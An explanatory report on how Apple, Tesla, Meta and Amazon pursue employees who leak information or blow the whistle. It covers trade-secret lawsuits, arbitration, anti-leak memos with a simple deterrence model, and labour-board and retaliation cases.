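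More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, but Apple will have to prove more than that in its trade secrets suit against the company. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that such hiring is legal in California, but that using confidential documents the employees had taken would be "a problem for OpenAI". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed a similar suit against OpenAI by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because asking new recruits about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Apple's allegation about physical parts, if Apple can prove it, goes further than anything Lin called routine.

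Apple sued another former employee, Shi, in August 2025 over secrets he allegedly took to the Chinese phone maker Oppo. Oppo asked the judge to release it from the case, saying Apple had not alleged that Oppo received any secrets, according to Law360's *Apple Inc. v. Shi et al* (2025).

In August, Apple said in its case against OpenAI that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple then accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, and OpenAI blamed Apple, saying it had "sloppy procedures" for removing departing employees' access, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026). Apple acknowledges the login fault in its complaint, which partly supports OpenAI's point.

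Four developments in October favoured Apple without settling who is right:

- On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to produce some documents quickly. He also let Apple question three individuals and a company representative under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).
- On 14 October he said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's information, though he called Apple's request to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that Apple's lawyer offered to limit the search to "a few bad apples".
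- On 16 October he approved an agreement between the companies. The defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that hold it. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that this made Apple's request for an injunction unnecessary but decided nothing about theft. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, puts the number of employees whose devices OpenAI would copy at 14.
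- By 28 October the court had ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

OpenAI made its own accusation just before the hearing on 14 October. It said an employee who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and then back had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. According to OpenAI's filing, the person also presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for this, that its policies forbid using former employers' secrets, and that OpenAI was trying to distract the court, Claims Journal reports.

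OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps bring its own claims. The timing makes the accusation look tactical, but it could still be true. If OpenAI brings claims, Apple may have to let its rival's lawyers examine its devices and records, which is one of the risks of suing another large company.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta used private arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. Her March 2025 memoir, *Careless People*, accused the company's leaders of misconduct, including in their dealings with China. Meta said the book combined old claims with false accusations about its executives.

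The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and, so far as she could, to stop its further publication. He found that Meta was likely to show she had broken a promise in her 2017 severance agreement not to disparage the company. Such a claim is much easier to win than a libel claim, where truth is a defence, because even a true statement can break the promise. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was accurate.

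The order did not bind her publisher, which had never signed the severance agreement. The publisher kept selling *Careless People*, which became a bestseller, helped by the publicity. Wynn-Williams could not promote the book, but in April 2025 she testified to a US Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China. That September a British MP, Louise Haigh, told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach of the agreement and was close to bankruptcy. Meta said she had not yet had to pay anything under the agreement.

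The arbitration failed to suppress the book but restricted its author. It might have worked much better against someone without a publisher, whose dispute would probably have stayed private.

### Amazon, Apple and the police

Amazon is known to have gone to the police over leaks of customers' data, but not of its own secrets. In January 2020 it told customers that an employee had passed their email addresses and phone numbers to an outsider. Amazon said it had fired "the individuals responsible" and was helping the authorities prosecute them, according to Bloomberg News' *Amazon says it fired employees who leaked emails, phone numbers* (2020). That week Ring, Amazon's video doorbell company, told US senators that it had fired at least four people in four years for improperly trying to see customers' videos.

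Later that year Amazon sent customers a similar notice about leaked email addresses. The notice mentioned one employee, but a spokesperson told Motherboard that Amazon had dismissed several people and referred them to law enforcement. Amazon would not say how many customers either leak had affected. These accounts come from Amazon itself, and it is unclear whether anyone was convicted. Few people would object to a company calling the police in such cases, because the customers are the main victims.

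In a 2018 memo warning staff against leaking, Apple said it had caught 29 leakers in 2017 and that 12 of them had been arrested. It said they included employees, contractors and people at its suppliers. Apple did not give the names, charges or countries of those arrested, so the figure cannot show how often people go to jail for talking to reporters.

The most likely explanation for the 12 arrests is that many were in China, given the Zhejiang data case that June and the long-running trade in stolen parts. Apple did not connect the memo to either, and the 22 detentions in Zhejiang do not match the 12 arrests, though police do not always arrest the people they detain. The best-known US prosecutions do not explain the number either, because the FBI did not charge Xiaolang Zhang until 2018, and the cases against Jizhong Chen and Weibao Wang came later.

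Passing product news to a reporter is also hard to prosecute. California's criminal law on trade secrets requires proof of intent, such as an intent to take the secret for one's own or someone else's use. In the Asteroid case, the California Court of Appeal noted that Apple had never shown that the leak met this requirement, although the trial judge had repeatedly called the leak a crime.

### How many leaks were in the public interest, and what a defence costs

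These companies are known to have taken ten actions over leaks, not counting arrests and federal prosecutions: six lawsuits by Apple, Tesla's suit against Tripp, Meta's arbitration against Wynn-Williams and two referrals by Amazon. Only the Tripp and Wynn-Williams cases were mainly about people who said they were exposing a company's conduct, though Apple's suit against Aude might partly count as a third. The other disclosures concerned products, designs or customers' data.

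The count covers only cases that became public, so it doesn't show that companies pursue whistleblowers only a fifth of the time. Arbitration exists partly to keep disputes private, and a company may prefer to dismiss a whistleblower quietly because a lawsuit would draw attention to the accusation. The count does show that companies have used the same contracts and laws in both kinds of case.

Defending against even a weak claim can be ruinous. Tripp waited more than two years for a judge to reject the $167 million claim, and by then he had lost his lawyers. The publishers in the Asteroid case had help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and still needed about 17 months to win. Apple then had to pay their side's legal fees, which press reports in 2007 put at about $700,000, more than most engineers could pay while waiting for a ruling.

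In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Suppose a former employee faces a claim for $500,000 that has only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and that defending it through a trial would cost $400,000. His expected cost of fighting is:

$400,000 + (0.10 × $500,000) = $450,000

He would save money by accepting any settlement below that, although he would probably win in court. The company may want something other than his money. Tesla's settlement also secured Tripp's silence, and Aude's case ended with an apology that other Apple employees could read.

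Federal trade-secret law lets a judge order a company that sued in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees. But a weak claim isn't necessarily made in bad faith, and the defendant usually has to pay for his defence until a judge decides whether it was.

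## Do publicised dismissals stop leaks?

Companies rarely sue leakers, so most warnings to their staff are about people who lost their jobs. Apple's best-known warning is an April 2018 memo, which said that 29 leakers had been caught the year before and 12 arrested. Fortune's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018) reprinted the memo in full. In it, Apple told staff that such people "can face extreme difficulty finding employment elsewhere". Thomas Moyer of Global Security added that the criminal consequences could become "part of your personal and professional identity forever".

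The memo also described some of the cases, without names. At a meeting earlier that year Craig Federighi, who ran software engineering, had said that some planned iPhone features would be late. Hundreds of engineers attended and thousands more people received the details. Apple found and dismissed the employee who told a reporter, and he told investigators he had not expected to be caught. Another employee, whom Apple identified "within days", had sent the press a link to an unreleased version of the iPhone's software. Digital forensics had also helped catch several employees who were giving information to a blogger at the site 9to5Mac.

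Tesla sent its staff a similar email in May 2019, after a run of unfavourable news stories, according to The Next Web's *This is the email Tesla sent employees* (2019). The full text, which NBC Bay Area published, lists five recent examples. Tesla dismissed one employee the day after they posted the dial-in details of an internal meeting, and another for giving journalists production numbers over Twitter. The other three concerned former employees whom Tesla accused of taking its information, two in lawsuits over trade secrets and one in a felony case. An employee who skimmed the list could easily have concluded that talking to a reporter was much the same as stealing designs for a rival.

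Meta told the press as well as its staff about the dismissals. In February 2025 it confirmed that it had dismissed roughly 20 people for leaking, and its spokesperson told Quartz that leaking broke the rules "no matter the intent" and that the company expected more dismissals. By mentioning intent, Meta told staff that it would not accept a good motive as an excuse. It did not disclose what these people had leaked or to whom.

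Apple's more recent warnings have come mainly through the courts. Andrew Aude's public apology appeared in the same month as Meta's dismissals, and Apple sued Jon Prosser that July. AppleInsider reports that the employee whose phone showed Prosser the new software seemingly knew nothing about the video call and gave Apple an audio message about it afterwards. Apple dismissed him anyway, so other employees learned that they could lose their jobs for carelessness too.

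Tesla and Amazon do not seem to have announced anything comparable about press leaks in 2025 or 2026. Amazon's publicised dismissals in 2020 concerned customers' data, and Amazon announced them in letters to the customers. Staff could read about the dismissals in the news but would have learned little from them about the risk of telling a reporter about Amazon's plans.

### What a would-be leaker weighs

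These warnings assume that people compare what they would gain by leaking with what they might lose. Call the gain B, the chance of getting caught p, and the cost of getting caught L. A person who reasons this way leaks only if:

B > p × L

People may leak for money, but also out of pride, for revenge or because they believe the public ought to know something. They risk their job, future jobs, legal bills and sometimes prison.

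Buyers offered some of Apple's factory workers as much as a year's wages for a stolen part, or about $4,200, based on an estimate cited by The Outline that basic pay was about $350 a month. Suppose that getting caught would cost a worker the equivalent of five years' wages. Stealing a part for a year's wages would then be worth the risk unless the chance of getting caught was above one in five. If Apple doubled the penalty, a chance above one in ten would be enough to deter the theft.

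The same arithmetic shows why a heavy penalty can fail. The employee who leaked Federighi's meeting thought Apple would not find him. If he put his chance of getting caught at zero, the expected penalty was also zero, however harsh the punishment. Apple therefore needed to convince staff that it would find leakers, and the memo claimed that they were "getting caught faster than ever". The year before, Lee Freedman had told staff that one investigation had taken three years. He meant to show that Apple does not give up, but an employee might have been more struck by how long the leaker had avoided getting caught.

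Motive matters just as much. The proud enthusiasts Freedman described gain little from leaking, so even a small risk ought to stop them if they think about it beforehand. Someone who believes the company is endangering the public may accept a much larger risk. This suggests that warnings should deter gossip most and whistleblowing least. But they may deter whistleblowers too, since a conscientious person with a family and a mortgage may also overestimate the danger.

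### The missing denominator

The memo gave the number of leakers Apple caught but not the number who leaked. If there were 100 leakers in 2017, Apple caught 29 per cent of them, which would frighten most people. If there were 1,000, it caught 2.9 per cent. Suppose an engineer thinks that losing her job and reputation would cost her $300,000. Her expected cost of leaking is:

0.29 × $300,000 = $87,000

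or

0.029 × $300,000 = $8,700

Apple's figure of 29 is consistent with both.

The total also combines employees, contractors and people at suppliers, and Apple did not say how many came from each group. If Apple had caught 25 of 30 people who stole from factories and 4 of 500 who talked to reporters, the total would still be 29, but the chance of being caught would have been 83 per cent for the first group and less than 1 per cent for the second. An engineer thinking of talking to a reporter would need to know the second figure, but could not work it out from the memo.

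Meta's figure has the same problem. The company had about 72,000 employees when it fired 20 for leaking (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information*), or about one in every 3,600. That ratio understates a leaker's chance of getting caught, because most employees had presumably leaked nothing.

A rise in the number of leakers caught would not be much evidence of whether dismissals stop leaks either. If Apple had caught 40 in 2018, that could have been because its investigators had improved or because more people had leaked. Some of the 29 caught in 2017 may have leaked well before that year, since an inquiry can take a long time.

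Apple could have given its staff a more useful number: the share of articles containing its confidential information that it had traced to a source. It has the information to calculate this, and a high share would have been a much stronger threat than the number 29 alone. Apple didn't publish the share, which is a small reason to suspect it was low, though Apple may simply have preferred not to tell leakers how well its methods work.

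The risk does build up for people who leak repeatedly. If each leak carries a 3 per cent chance of detection, and these chances are independent, someone who leaks ten times has a chance of getting caught at least once of:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

The true figure is probably higher, because each new leak also gives investigators another list of people to compare with the earlier lists. A company may still catch many of the people who leak to a blogger for years, even if it catches few of those who leak once.

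### Apple's stolen casings

The best evidence that leak hunting can work comes from Apple's factories. David Rice told staff at the 2017 briefing that thieves had taken 387 casings in 2014 and 57 in 2015. Fifty of those 57 disappeared on the night Apple announced the product, when little about it was still secret. In 2016, he said, Apple produced 65 million casings and lost four, or about one in 16 million. The 2018 memo also said that Apple's programmes had "nearly eliminated" the theft of prototypes and products from factories.

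These are Apple's own figures, and two of them look odd. The company bought back about 30,000 casings in 2013, so a count of 387 a year later would be a fall of almost 99 per cent, which suggests that the two numbers measure different things. The 65 million seems too low, because Apple sold 50.8 million iPhones in a single quarter in early 2017. Rice was probably counting only some models, or only the months before a launch. He could also count only the thefts that Apple had noticed. Still, factory theft probably did fall a great deal. Rice was explaining to employees why their own campuses had become the bigger problem, which would have been a strange argument if factories were still losing large numbers of parts.

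It is much less clear that fear of dismissal caused the fall. Guards checked workers every time they entered or left. These checks made thieves more likely to be caught, but they also stopped casings from leaving, and Rice's figures don't separate the two effects.

Information is harder to guard than physical parts. Stealing a casing leaves the stock one short, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and remembering a meeting removes nothing. Thieves at Apple's suppliers hid parts in their underwear, threw them over fences and flushed them down toilets to collect from the sewer. An engineer can walk out through the front door and describe next year's iPhone to a reporter by phone that evening.

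The company also has to share the information with some employees, because they need it for their work. It can limit how many people know something by compartmenting, but after that it mostly has to rely on loyalty and fear.

Leaks from Apple's campuses overtook those from its supply chain in 2016. Rice thought the "noise" on the campuses had always been high, and that Apple had noticed it only when the factories became quieter. For years, he said, staff had asked why they should put up with strict rules when the suppliers leaked so much. Apple had by then stopped much of the leaking that guards could prevent, and its briefings and memos were supposed to address the rest.

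### Leaks after the warnings

Those briefings and memos leaked too. The Outline obtained the 2017 briefing, which Apple had titled "Stopping Leakers", and Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter, obtained the 2018 memo. Daring Fireball's *Company-Wide Apple Memo on ‘The Impact of Leaks’ Leaks* points out that Gurman had also received the leak about Federighi's meeting, the first case in the memo. John Gruber, who writes the site, speculated that every case in the memo may have involved Gurman. Apple had dismissed one of Gurman's sources, and then someone sent him the memo announcing it. A well-connected reporter can replace a source unless the company can frighten everyone.

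Between the briefing and the memo, the press also published details of the iPhone X, a new Apple Watch, new iPads and an augmented-reality headset, according to Fortune. The headset was still years from release, so the leaks revealed some of Apple's longer-term plans as well as products about to go on sale.

Apple's internal messages still reach reporters. On 1 September 2026 John Ternus sent staff his first memo as chief executive, and MacRumors published it the same day in *Read John Ternus' First Memo to Apple Employees as CEO* (2026). This is weak evidence about deterrence, because the memo praised Tim Cook and thanked people for their good wishes, and Apple had little reason to look for whoever passed it on.

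The evidence from Meta is stronger, because much of what leaked there was embarrassing. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg complained at a staff meeting that "everything I say leaks", and a recording reached several news outlets almost at once. The same day, The Verge obtained a memo in which Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, threatened leakers with dismissal. TechYes' *Meta warns leakers leaked memo*, a copy of The Verge's report, quotes Rosen as saying Meta had "recently terminated relationships with employees who leaked". In February the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Meta was "making progress on catching people". A recording of his remarks also leaked, and later that month Meta announced roughly 20 dismissals.

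The leaks had not stopped by 2026. In the second week of June alone, three accounts of Meta's internal affairs reached the public:

- Meta told staff in a memo on the Tuesday that it would limit their use of AI tools because of the cost, and by Friday Mann (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, had reported it.
- That same Friday, Reuters described a memo in which Zuckerberg admitted "mistakes" in reorganising the workforce around AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026) carried the story and said that Meta declined to comment.
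- An employee interrupted a livestreamed presentation to thousands of colleagues with an angry attack on the company, and Raw Story's *'Gulag': Revolt ignites against Mark Zuckerberg inside Meta's massive AI unit* (2026) covered it within days.

Later that month Meta suspended its programme for recording employees' keystrokes. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quoted posts from internal forums, including a joke about the incident, and cited people at Meta who spoke without authorisation, even though the company had just shown how closely it could watch them.

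The largest leak came in August, when Reuters published *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation based on internal documents and people familiar with the plan. It described Project OT, which Zuckerberg and his deputies had devised at a retreat in January. Executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 per cent in two rounds of layoffs. Meta cut 10 per cent of its staff in May and called off planning for the second round.

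Project OT is evidence both for and against the idea that publicised dismissals stop leaks. Documents about the plan, one of Meta's most sensitive, reached Reuters 18 months after the dismissals. But according to Reuters, nobody had previously reported the scale of the restructuring, so Meta had kept that out of the press for about seven months. By the time it was reported, the first layoffs had happened and Meta had dropped the second. Memos to the whole company leaked within days, while this plan, which far fewer people had seen, took much longer. This suggests that the number of people who know a secret may matter more than their fear of being dismissed.

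Four years after Tesla's warning email, two former employees gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt data on more than 75,000 people, including Social Security numbers, according to Axios' *Tesla says insiders leaked employees' data* (2023). If they had already left Tesla when they contacted the newspaper, the threat of dismissal could not have deterred them, and only the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution could have.

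Amazon's plans also leaked in October 2025, when several people told a reporter that the company was about to cut up to 15 per cent of its human resources staff, according to *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* (Del Rey, 2025). Three months later Amazon accidentally revealed another round of job cuts when an executive assistant sent staff a calendar invitation with a draft email about "Project Dawn" attached, according to *Amazon's 'Project Dawn' email leak accidentally exposes global redundancies* (InvestmentNews, 2026). Threats might make people check their attachments more carefully, but they can't deter someone who doesn't know they are disclosing anything.

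### The leaks that never happened

Press reports can't show whether the warnings failed, because they cover only the leaks that occurred. Suppose Meta had 120 leaks in the year after the dismissals, or more than two a week. The dismissals would have prevented 80 leaks if Meta would otherwise have had 200, and none if it would have had 120 anyway, but the newspaper coverage would be the same in either case.

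Comparing the years before and after a warning is not much better, because the reasons for leaking change. Between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, Meta began recording its employees' keystrokes and then laid off a tenth of them. Both would have made staff angrier, which raises B in the formula above. The layoffs also lowered L a little. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of losing her job anyway has about a tenth less to lose from dismissal, and someone already given notice has far less to lose. Leaks could therefore have increased even if the dismissals frightened many people.

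According to Quartz, Bosworth had told staff that people expected a leak to put pressure on the company to change, but that "the opposite is more likely". The events of 2026 probably made this harder to believe. Staff protested, some leaked, and Meta let them pause the tracking, then suspended it, and dropped the second round of layoffs. The leaks may have contributed little, since Reuters also pointed to disappointing results from the AI agents and doubts among investors, and a data exposure prompted the suspension, but an angry employee could still reasonably have decided that Bosworth was wrong.

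A lack of leaks is also hard to interpret. At the 2017 briefing, Rice was delighted that Gruber had mocked Gurman for having no juicy details about Apple's HomePod speaker before its release. The staff who worked on the speaker may have been afraid, loyal or few in number, or Gurman may have been busy with the next iPhone. A company could separate these explanations by sending a warning to a randomly chosen half of its departments and counting the leaks traceable to each half over the following months. None of the four companies has published such a test.

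Meta combined fear with tighter control of staff meetings. It stopped letting employees vote on which questions Zuckerberg would answer, and it removed the chat for commenting on live presentations. Zuckerberg told them he would no longer discuss certain "value-destroying" subjects. Withholding information works even on people whom no threat would deter, since they can't leak what he hasn't told them, but it also leaves other employees less informed.

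Warnings can also silence people who had no intention of breaking the rules. Chris Baker, a lawyer for an employee Google had dismissed over leaked posts, told Bloomberg in 2018 that technology companies define confidential information so broadly that "employees don't say anything, even about issues they’re allowed to talk about". Baker was arguing his client's side, but the broad rule that Apple later dropped in its settlement with the National Labor Relations Board gives him some support. If he is right, these warnings deter some speech that the law protects.

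## What happens when the person exposed was reporting wrongdoing or organising?

What US employees may disclose depends mostly on the subject and on whom they tell. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to a reporter about them, but it generally excludes supervisors and independent contractors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a superior. California also protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or to someone at work with the power to investigate it. These laws do much less for employees who give internal documents to the press. Martin Tripp, for example, went to a reporter before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he ended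 up paying Tesla.

### Apple

In 2017 David Rice assured Apple staff that they could reveal their salaries and report crimes to law enforcement, which was roughly in line with the law. Apple's written rules were less clear. The NLRB's *Complaint and Notice of Hearing*, issued in September 2024, reproduces the confidentiality agreement Apple used in 2021. The agreement listed "compensation" as proprietary information, alongside source code and prototypes. A footnote said that nothing in it restricted employees' right to speak about wages, hours or working conditions "as legally permitted". An employee therefore had to find the footnote and know some labour law to learn that she could tell a colleague her salary.

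Apple's conduct policy had a similar exception. Until August 2022, the passage on employees' rights did not mention harassment, discrimination or other conduct an employee had reason to think was unlawful.

Ashley Gjøvik, a senior engineering program manager, began raising concerns in 2021 about possible contamination at her office. The NLRB's *Order Severing Cases, Amended Complaint and Notice of Hearing* alleges that a director told her in March not to discuss such concerns with colleagues and said this was a warning. It also alleges that in April an employee relations representative gave her a five-point test to apply before she raised a safety concern with other staff. The information had to be complete and accurate, and it could not cause panic or "make an assessment about safety". She was also supposed to talk directly to Apple's health and safety department. It is hard to see how anyone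 could warn a colleague about a hazard and still pass that test. No judge is known to have ruled on these allegations.

Apple put Gjøvik on leave in August. She filed a charge with the labour board on 26 August, and Apple dismissed her about two weeks later. In the dismissal letter, which she made public, Apple accused her of disclosing confidential product information and failing to cooperate with its investigation. She had spoken publicly about an internal app that collected images of employees' faces to help Apple develop its face-recognition system. Those comments could reasonably be called either a disclosure of a product secret or a complaint about how Apple treated its staff, so it matters who decides between the two descriptions.

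Tim Cook's message to staff came later that September. According to Entrepreneur, a reporter had tweeted a detailed summary of an internal meeting. Engadget's *US labor board drops allegation that Apple's CEO violated employees' rights* (2025) says managers had answered questions there about pay equity and a Texas law against abortion, and MacRumors' *NLRB Withdraws Claims That Tim Cook's Anti-Leak Email Violated Labor Laws* (2025) adds that working from home also came up. Cook wrote that Apple was doing everything in its power to find the leakers and that such people "do not belong" at the company. He said Apple did not tolerate disclosing confidential information, "whether it's product IP or the details of a confidential meeting".

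Pay equity and working from home are working conditions, so staff had a right to discuss them. Apple had a fair argument that this right did not extend to passing on everything an executive had said at a private meeting. But Cook mentioned no exception for pay or conditions, so a cautious employee could easily have concluded that the whole subject was off limits.

Apple's search for whoever leaked the meeting soon led to Janneke Parrish, a leader of #AppleToo, a campaign that collected employees' accounts of discrimination and harassment. She denied the leak and told The Verge that Apple had investigated her for it, then dismissed her for deleting files and apps from her work devices before handing them over. An employer can reasonably object to someone deleting evidence, but on her account, Apple never had to show that she had leaked anything, because the investigation gave it a different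 reason to dismiss her.

Gjøvik's charges led to two cases with very different outcomes. In October 2021 she challenged Apple's rules. The board's regional office took almost three years to issue a complaint, and Apple settled in April 2025, before a hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal* (2025) reports that the agreement covered employees nationwide. The NLRB's *Notice to Employees*, which Apple had to post for 60 days, commits the company, whenever its policy restricts contact with the press, to telling staff that they have the right to answer press inquiries about their own pay and working conditions. Staff still need approval to publish articles about Apple's products.

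HR Grapevine's *Apple lawsuit prompts nationwide labor rights reset on confidentiality* (2025) calls the agreement a "landmark settlement". She won better rules for all her former colleagues but did not get her job back, because her dismissal was part of the other case. The official docket for this one, the NLRB's *Apple Inc*, lists only a claim about coercive rules.

Most of the second case was withdrawn. In December 2024 the board's regional office issued a complaint about Apple's treatment of her, but in September 2025 it withdrew the claims that Apple had suspended and fired her unlawfully. It also dropped its claims about Cook's email and Parrish's dismissal, Engadget reports. The board had earlier concluded, after an investigation, that the email and Apple's conduct interfered with employees' rights. Bloomberg described the reversal as an example of the board becoming friendlier to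 companies under President Trump. No judge had ruled on the email, so neither the earlier conclusion nor the withdrawal settles whether Cook broke the law.

The remaining allegations were that Apple stopped Gjøvik from discussing safety and from using Slack, the workplace messaging service, while she was on leave. The board scheduled a hearing for 16 December 2025, but its outcome does not seem to be public. Gjøvik (2026) has since filed another charge against Apple with the board, and no finding on it seems to be public.

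She is also suing Apple in federal court. In February 2025 a judge let many of her retaliation claims go forward, including some under California's whistleblower and workplace safety laws, according to *Decision & Order in Gjovik v Apple* (Gjøvik, 2025). The judge did not decide whether Apple had retaliated.

### Amazon

Amazon's monitoring of its delivery drivers ended much faster, and no agency was involved. In September 2020 Vice reported that Amazon staff had been collecting posts from dozens of closed Facebook groups run by Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars. The staff sorted the posts by subject and watched for plans to strike or protest. Vice found out because someone had left the monitoring tool and its documents open on the internet.

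Amazon replied that one group within its delivery team had been gathering information from closed groups to support drivers. It said the approach did not meet its standards and that the group had stopped. Some of the posts probably described problems with the app or parcels that Amazon would want to fix. That explains why it read them, but not why it tracked strike plans. The company had also been advertising for intelligence analysts to follow "labor organizing threats", so the delivery group was not the only part of Amazon interested in the subject.

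Nobody outside Amazon is known to have checked that the monitoring stopped. A security mistake and a press report helped the drivers, who would have had trouble making Amazon stop by themselves. Amazon treats them as independent contractors, whom the labour act generally does not protect.

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa had more legal protection because they were employees. Both worked in Amazon's technology offices and had publicly criticised the company's effect on the climate and its treatment of warehouse workers during the pandemic. Amazon fired them in April 2020. They had spoken under their own names, so no investigator had to find them, and they had not leaked a product plan or a confidential document.

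Amazon said it had dismissed Cunningham and Costa for "repeatedly violating internal policies". One of these, a communications policy, barred employees from speaking about Amazon's business without a manager's approval, according to NECN. That rule covers almost anything an employee could say about a warehouse. Cunningham and Costa argued that Amazon had enforced its policies selectively. In their October 2020 charge, they also accused the company of making rules that "chill and restrain" staff from using their rights, Insurance Journal (2021) reports.

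In April 2021 the labour board found the dismissals illegal and said it would bring a case unless Amazon settled. Amazon disagreed with the finding but settled that September, as Axios' *Amazon settles with fired tech workers who criticized company* (2021) reports. According to the two women, Amazon had to pay their lost wages and post a notice to its technology and warehouse workers across the country. By settling, Amazon avoided an order to rehire the women and a trial in which witnesses would have described how it treated its staff.

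Their case was about as strong as such cases get. They had acted together and criticised working conditions, and Amazon did not dispute what they had said or done in public. Even so, they spent more than a year without the jobs the board thought Amazon had no right to take away.

### Meta

Frances Haugen avoided an investigation by leaving Facebook before it suspected her. She was a product manager who had worked on election misinformation, and by the time she left in May 2021 she had copied thousands of pages of internal documents. Many of them were on an internal network that staff far outside her team could read. The Wall Street Journal based its articles that September on the documents.

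Haugen assumed that Facebook's security staff would eventually review her activity. According to the Journal, she left them a message by typing into the internal search box that she did not hate Facebook and wanted to save it. Facebook probably already had the records that could have exposed her, but it apparently had no reason to examine them until the articles appeared.

She also prepared her legal position by having her lawyers file complaints with the SEC. In October 2021 she named herself on television, two days before testifying to a Senate subcommittee. Facebook said she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. That is a fair reason to doubt her account of the executives' motives, but not the documents. A Facebook executive told senators that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to Congress,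 and it is not known to have sued her. The SEC does not seem to have brought a case based on her complaints.

No court or agency ever had to protect Haugen. She had already resigned, she had lawyers, and within days she was so famous that suing her would have made Facebook look terrible. Few employees have all of these advantages. That October, the New York Times reported that Facebook had made the next disclosure harder by restricting some of its internal discussion groups on safety.

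In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Meta had taken to arbitration over her memoir, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In September two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told another Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed or discouraged research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta said that the claims relied on selected documents and gave a false picture, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on issues such as young people's safety and well-being since the start of 2022. That number doesn't refute the allegation, because Meta could have approved many studies and still interfered with the most awkward ones. No authority is known to have ruled on the dispute.

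Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued Meta and several executives, including Mark Zuckerberg (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*). He alleges that the company deliberately left serious flaws unfixed. According to Schneier, in *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, Baig alleges in his complaint that roughly 100,000 accounts a day were taken over in 2022. He also alleges that by 2024 as many as 400,000 users a day were losing access to their accounts.

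Meta fired Baig in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the SEC. A month before the dismissal, he had also told Meta about a retaliation complaint to the Department of Labor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). WhatsApp replied that he had lost his job for poor performance and was now spreading distorted claims. The timing is suspicious, but it would look the same if a manager had already decided to dismiss Baig and he had expected it.

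The court has not reached that question. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit because Baig had not sufficiently alleged that he reported the kind of violation Sarbanes-Oxley covers, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She found that his security complaints did not relate to internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he can file a revised complaint. No later ruling seems to be public.

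Baig's case shows how narrow the protection is. He raised his concerns internally and then with regulators instead of the press, which is what companies usually say they want. He could still lose even if all his claims about hacked accounts are true, because endangering users does not necessarily defraud shareholders.

Choosing the right law may not be enough either. In *Han v. Pfizer*, a compliance data analyst at the drug company reported suspected illegal activity internally, and Pfizer dismissed him for poor performance. A federal court in California ruled for Pfizer without a trial, despite evidence that the law protected his report, according to Proskauer's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing* (2026). Some whistleblowers are bad at their jobs, and the law should still allow employers to dismiss them, but employers also write the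 performance reviews that can be used to justify a dismissal.

### Tesla

In March 2019 Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla service technician in Norway, badly burned his hands putting out a fire in a car at a delivery event. Elon Musk emailed to congratulate him. Krupski wrote back about flammable materials and missing fire extinguishers, and Musk acknowledged the problem.

Within weeks, Krupski noticed monitoring software on his work laptop, according to *Lukasz Krupski*, an account by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. His manager told him that the emails to Musk had caused trouble. Tesla then moved him to a less visible job and gave him a formal sanction. Much of this comes from Krupski. Companies install such software for ordinary security reasons, so the timing alone does not show that Tesla was watching him because of his complaints.

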